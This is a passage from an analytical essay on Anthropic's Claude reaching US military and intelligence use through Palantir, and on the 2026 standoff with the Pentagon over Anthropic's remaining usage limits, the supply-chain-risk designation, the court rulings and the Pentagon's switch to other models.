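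Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, saw a contradiction between the deal and Anthropic's stated concern for humanity. Another critic expected agencies to use Claude mostly for common requests, but wrote that a policy could not guarantee this, especially on Amazon hardware that Anthropic neither controlled nor inspected. He concluded that Anthropic took AI safety to mean preventing unintended harm, not harm in general.

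Several people objected that the government exceptions included no way to verify compliance. One pointed out that Facebook's rules against disinformation had not stopped US agencies from running campaigns there, and cited an American campaign against vaccines in the Philippines as the kind of work Claude might do. Another said that usage policies are not commitments and predicted that Anthropic would permit weapons development if it became profitable enough.

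### The Pentagon's and Palantir's positions

The Pentagon's argument, which became public in 2026, was that a company can decline to sell to the military, but if it does sell, it should not decide which lawful operations its product may support. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, made the constitutional argument that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

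A senior official also raised a practical objection to Anthropic's two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The official told Axios in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the limits had large gray areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) about the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

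Anthropic replied that it knew its product's weaknesses. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Albergotti drew a comparison with a fighter-jet maker, which may warn that a plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison is fair for the weapons limit but fits the surveillance limit less well, because Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That is a judgment about what the law should be, and the Pentagon's central argument is that a supplier should not make such judgments.

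Palantir sided with the Pentagon. According to Albergotti, the company does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, as a matter of principle. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that technology companies that take white-collar jobs and also "screw the military" could cause the industry's technology to be nationalized. Karp did not name Anthropic, but he spoke days after the government banned it. Palantir also had a commercial reason for its position, since limits on Claude also limited the software Palantir was selling.

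### When military use began

Some accounts date military use of Claude to 2024 and others to March 2025 because they describe different models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025.

The federal appeals court in Washington went a little further in an April 2026 order, writing that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The phrase could cover anything from supply planning to a strike. Neither court said whether the first use came through Palantir, and AWS had been offering Claude to the intelligence community since June 2024. If the first use did come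 through Palantir's government environment, it began in November 2024 or later.

### Whether Claude stayed with analysis and documents

The best evidence that it did not is Maven, Palantir's targeting software. In March 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*).

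In September, Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, told reporters that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). His statement confirmed that Claude had been in the Pentagon's main targeting system, but its role there is not public. It could have been summarizing reports for analysts, ranking targets or both.

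The evidence on Venezuela is weaker. Albergotti reported that Claude appeared, through AIP, on the screens of officials monitoring the January 2026 raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Axios, relying at least partly on an unnamed senior official, also reported that the military used Claude in the operation through the Palantir partnership. Anthropic denied having discussed the raid with the Pentagon or, beyond routine technical matters, with Palantir, but it did not publicly deny that the military had used Claude. Albergotti thought that Claude had played "no meaningful role" in the capture. That is compatible with the reports, since officials could have had Claude open during the raid without it affecting the operation.

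Fox News reported that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran, with humans making the final decisions. That phrase covers many products besides Claude. In early March, Reuters could not determine whether Maven had played a part in the Venezuela raid or the strikes on Iran.

One of the strikes on Iran hit a school in Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful US attack and counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

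Amodei's answer shows that Anthropic could not find out whether Claude had contributed to one of the most criticized strikes of the war, though it isn't evidence that Claude was involved. By then, Anthropic's limits allowed Claude to help with targeting under human oversight, which the 2024 terms probably did not. Hubinger's November 2024 argument defended intelligence analysis, so it does not automatically extend to targeting.

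Sankar rejects the idea that AI is choosing targets. He described targeting as a process in an October 2026 television interview, covered in Stan's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026). He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That leaves about 14 seconds per strike, so if the same person is supposed to check every target, the check is close to worthless. Sankar may have meant only assigning aircraft and weapons to targets that other people had already approved, in which case the figure is less alarming. He did not attribute the speed-up to Claude.

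### Whether written limits held through a contractor

Anthropic could not observe or block the Pentagon's use of Claude, so its limits depended on what it could learn from Palantir and on whether Palantir and the agencies kept their word.

Albergotti's account of the weeks after the Maduro raid suggests how badly the first part could go. According to a senior defense official, someone from Anthropic discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The official said the executive took this as disapproval, was alarmed that Anthropic might resist the use of its technology in an operation, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Several people briefed on the matter said this led to the rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

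Anthropic called the account false. In his March memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in warfighting systems, probably referring to the same exchange. He later said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a Pentagon software vendor. The court could not tell whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else, and noted that Michael had identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use.

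If the Pentagon's version is accurate, Anthropic's only practical way to check whether a customer was following its terms was to ask the contractor, and the contractor treated a question as a threat and passed it on to the customer. The critics in 2024 had worried that nobody would be able to verify compliance, but they did not foresee that Anthropic might lose the customer just by asking.

Written limits did have some force, though. Albergotti reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. The contractors asked for permission when they could have used Claude without telling Anthropic. The Pentagon also worked hard to get the limits removed, which would be odd if its officials felt free to ignore them.

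That effort began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the last two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

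OpenAI, Google and xAI were more flexible. Axios reported that all three had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, and the unnamed official said one had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work too.

Anyone who predicted in 2024 that Anthropic would give up its restrictions for money was therefore right about most of them. But Anthropic kept the last two when keeping them was very expensive, which suggests that a usage policy can sometimes be a commitment. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon broke either limit, but a violation on a classified network might not leave any public evidence.

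### Whether cooperation brought influence

For most of 2025 the supporters seemed to be right. In July the Pentagon's chief AI office signed a two-year prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, directly with Anthropic rather than through Palantir. Anthropic would help the Pentagon work out where advanced AI was most useful, build prototypes tuned on the department's data, and advise on how adversaries might misuse AI. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches.

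The relationship collapsed within a week in February 2026. On the 24th, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

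Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026).

Each side can find support in these events. A supporter would say the deal put Anthropic in a position to refuse. The defense secretary had to argue about autonomous weapons with a company that had no official power over him, and the argument became national. On 4 March, with the ban already in force, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and writing "we are very close here". Engagement evidently survived, at least outside the Pentagon. By April the government was discussing how to work with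 Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it.

Anthropic had hoped to shape how the government used AI, but a critic would point out that the Pentagon still wanted the two limits gone and replaced Claude with models from less demanding suppliers. The government also restricted AI suppliers through a presidential memo in June, which required them to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

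Michael concluded that the Pentagon's mistake had been relying on a single model. That reliance also explains much of Anthropic's influence while it lasted. In February an official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. Anthropic was able to refuse the military because of this reliance, but its refusal gave the military a reason to look for alternatives.

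The critics have the stronger argument here on the Pentagon's policy. But I would not say that engagement failed, because nobody knows what terms the Pentagon would have demanded from the industry if Anthropic had stayed out.

### The courts and the phase-out

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling did not require it to keep using Claude.

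The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and said its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

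On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

In early March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline would have fallen at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

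Six days later, Sankar said, "It's already been replaced," and added that the change had no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael had told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. Neither man published test results, and both had reasons to call the switch painless. Michael had pushed for it, and Sankar sells a platform whose customers can change models.
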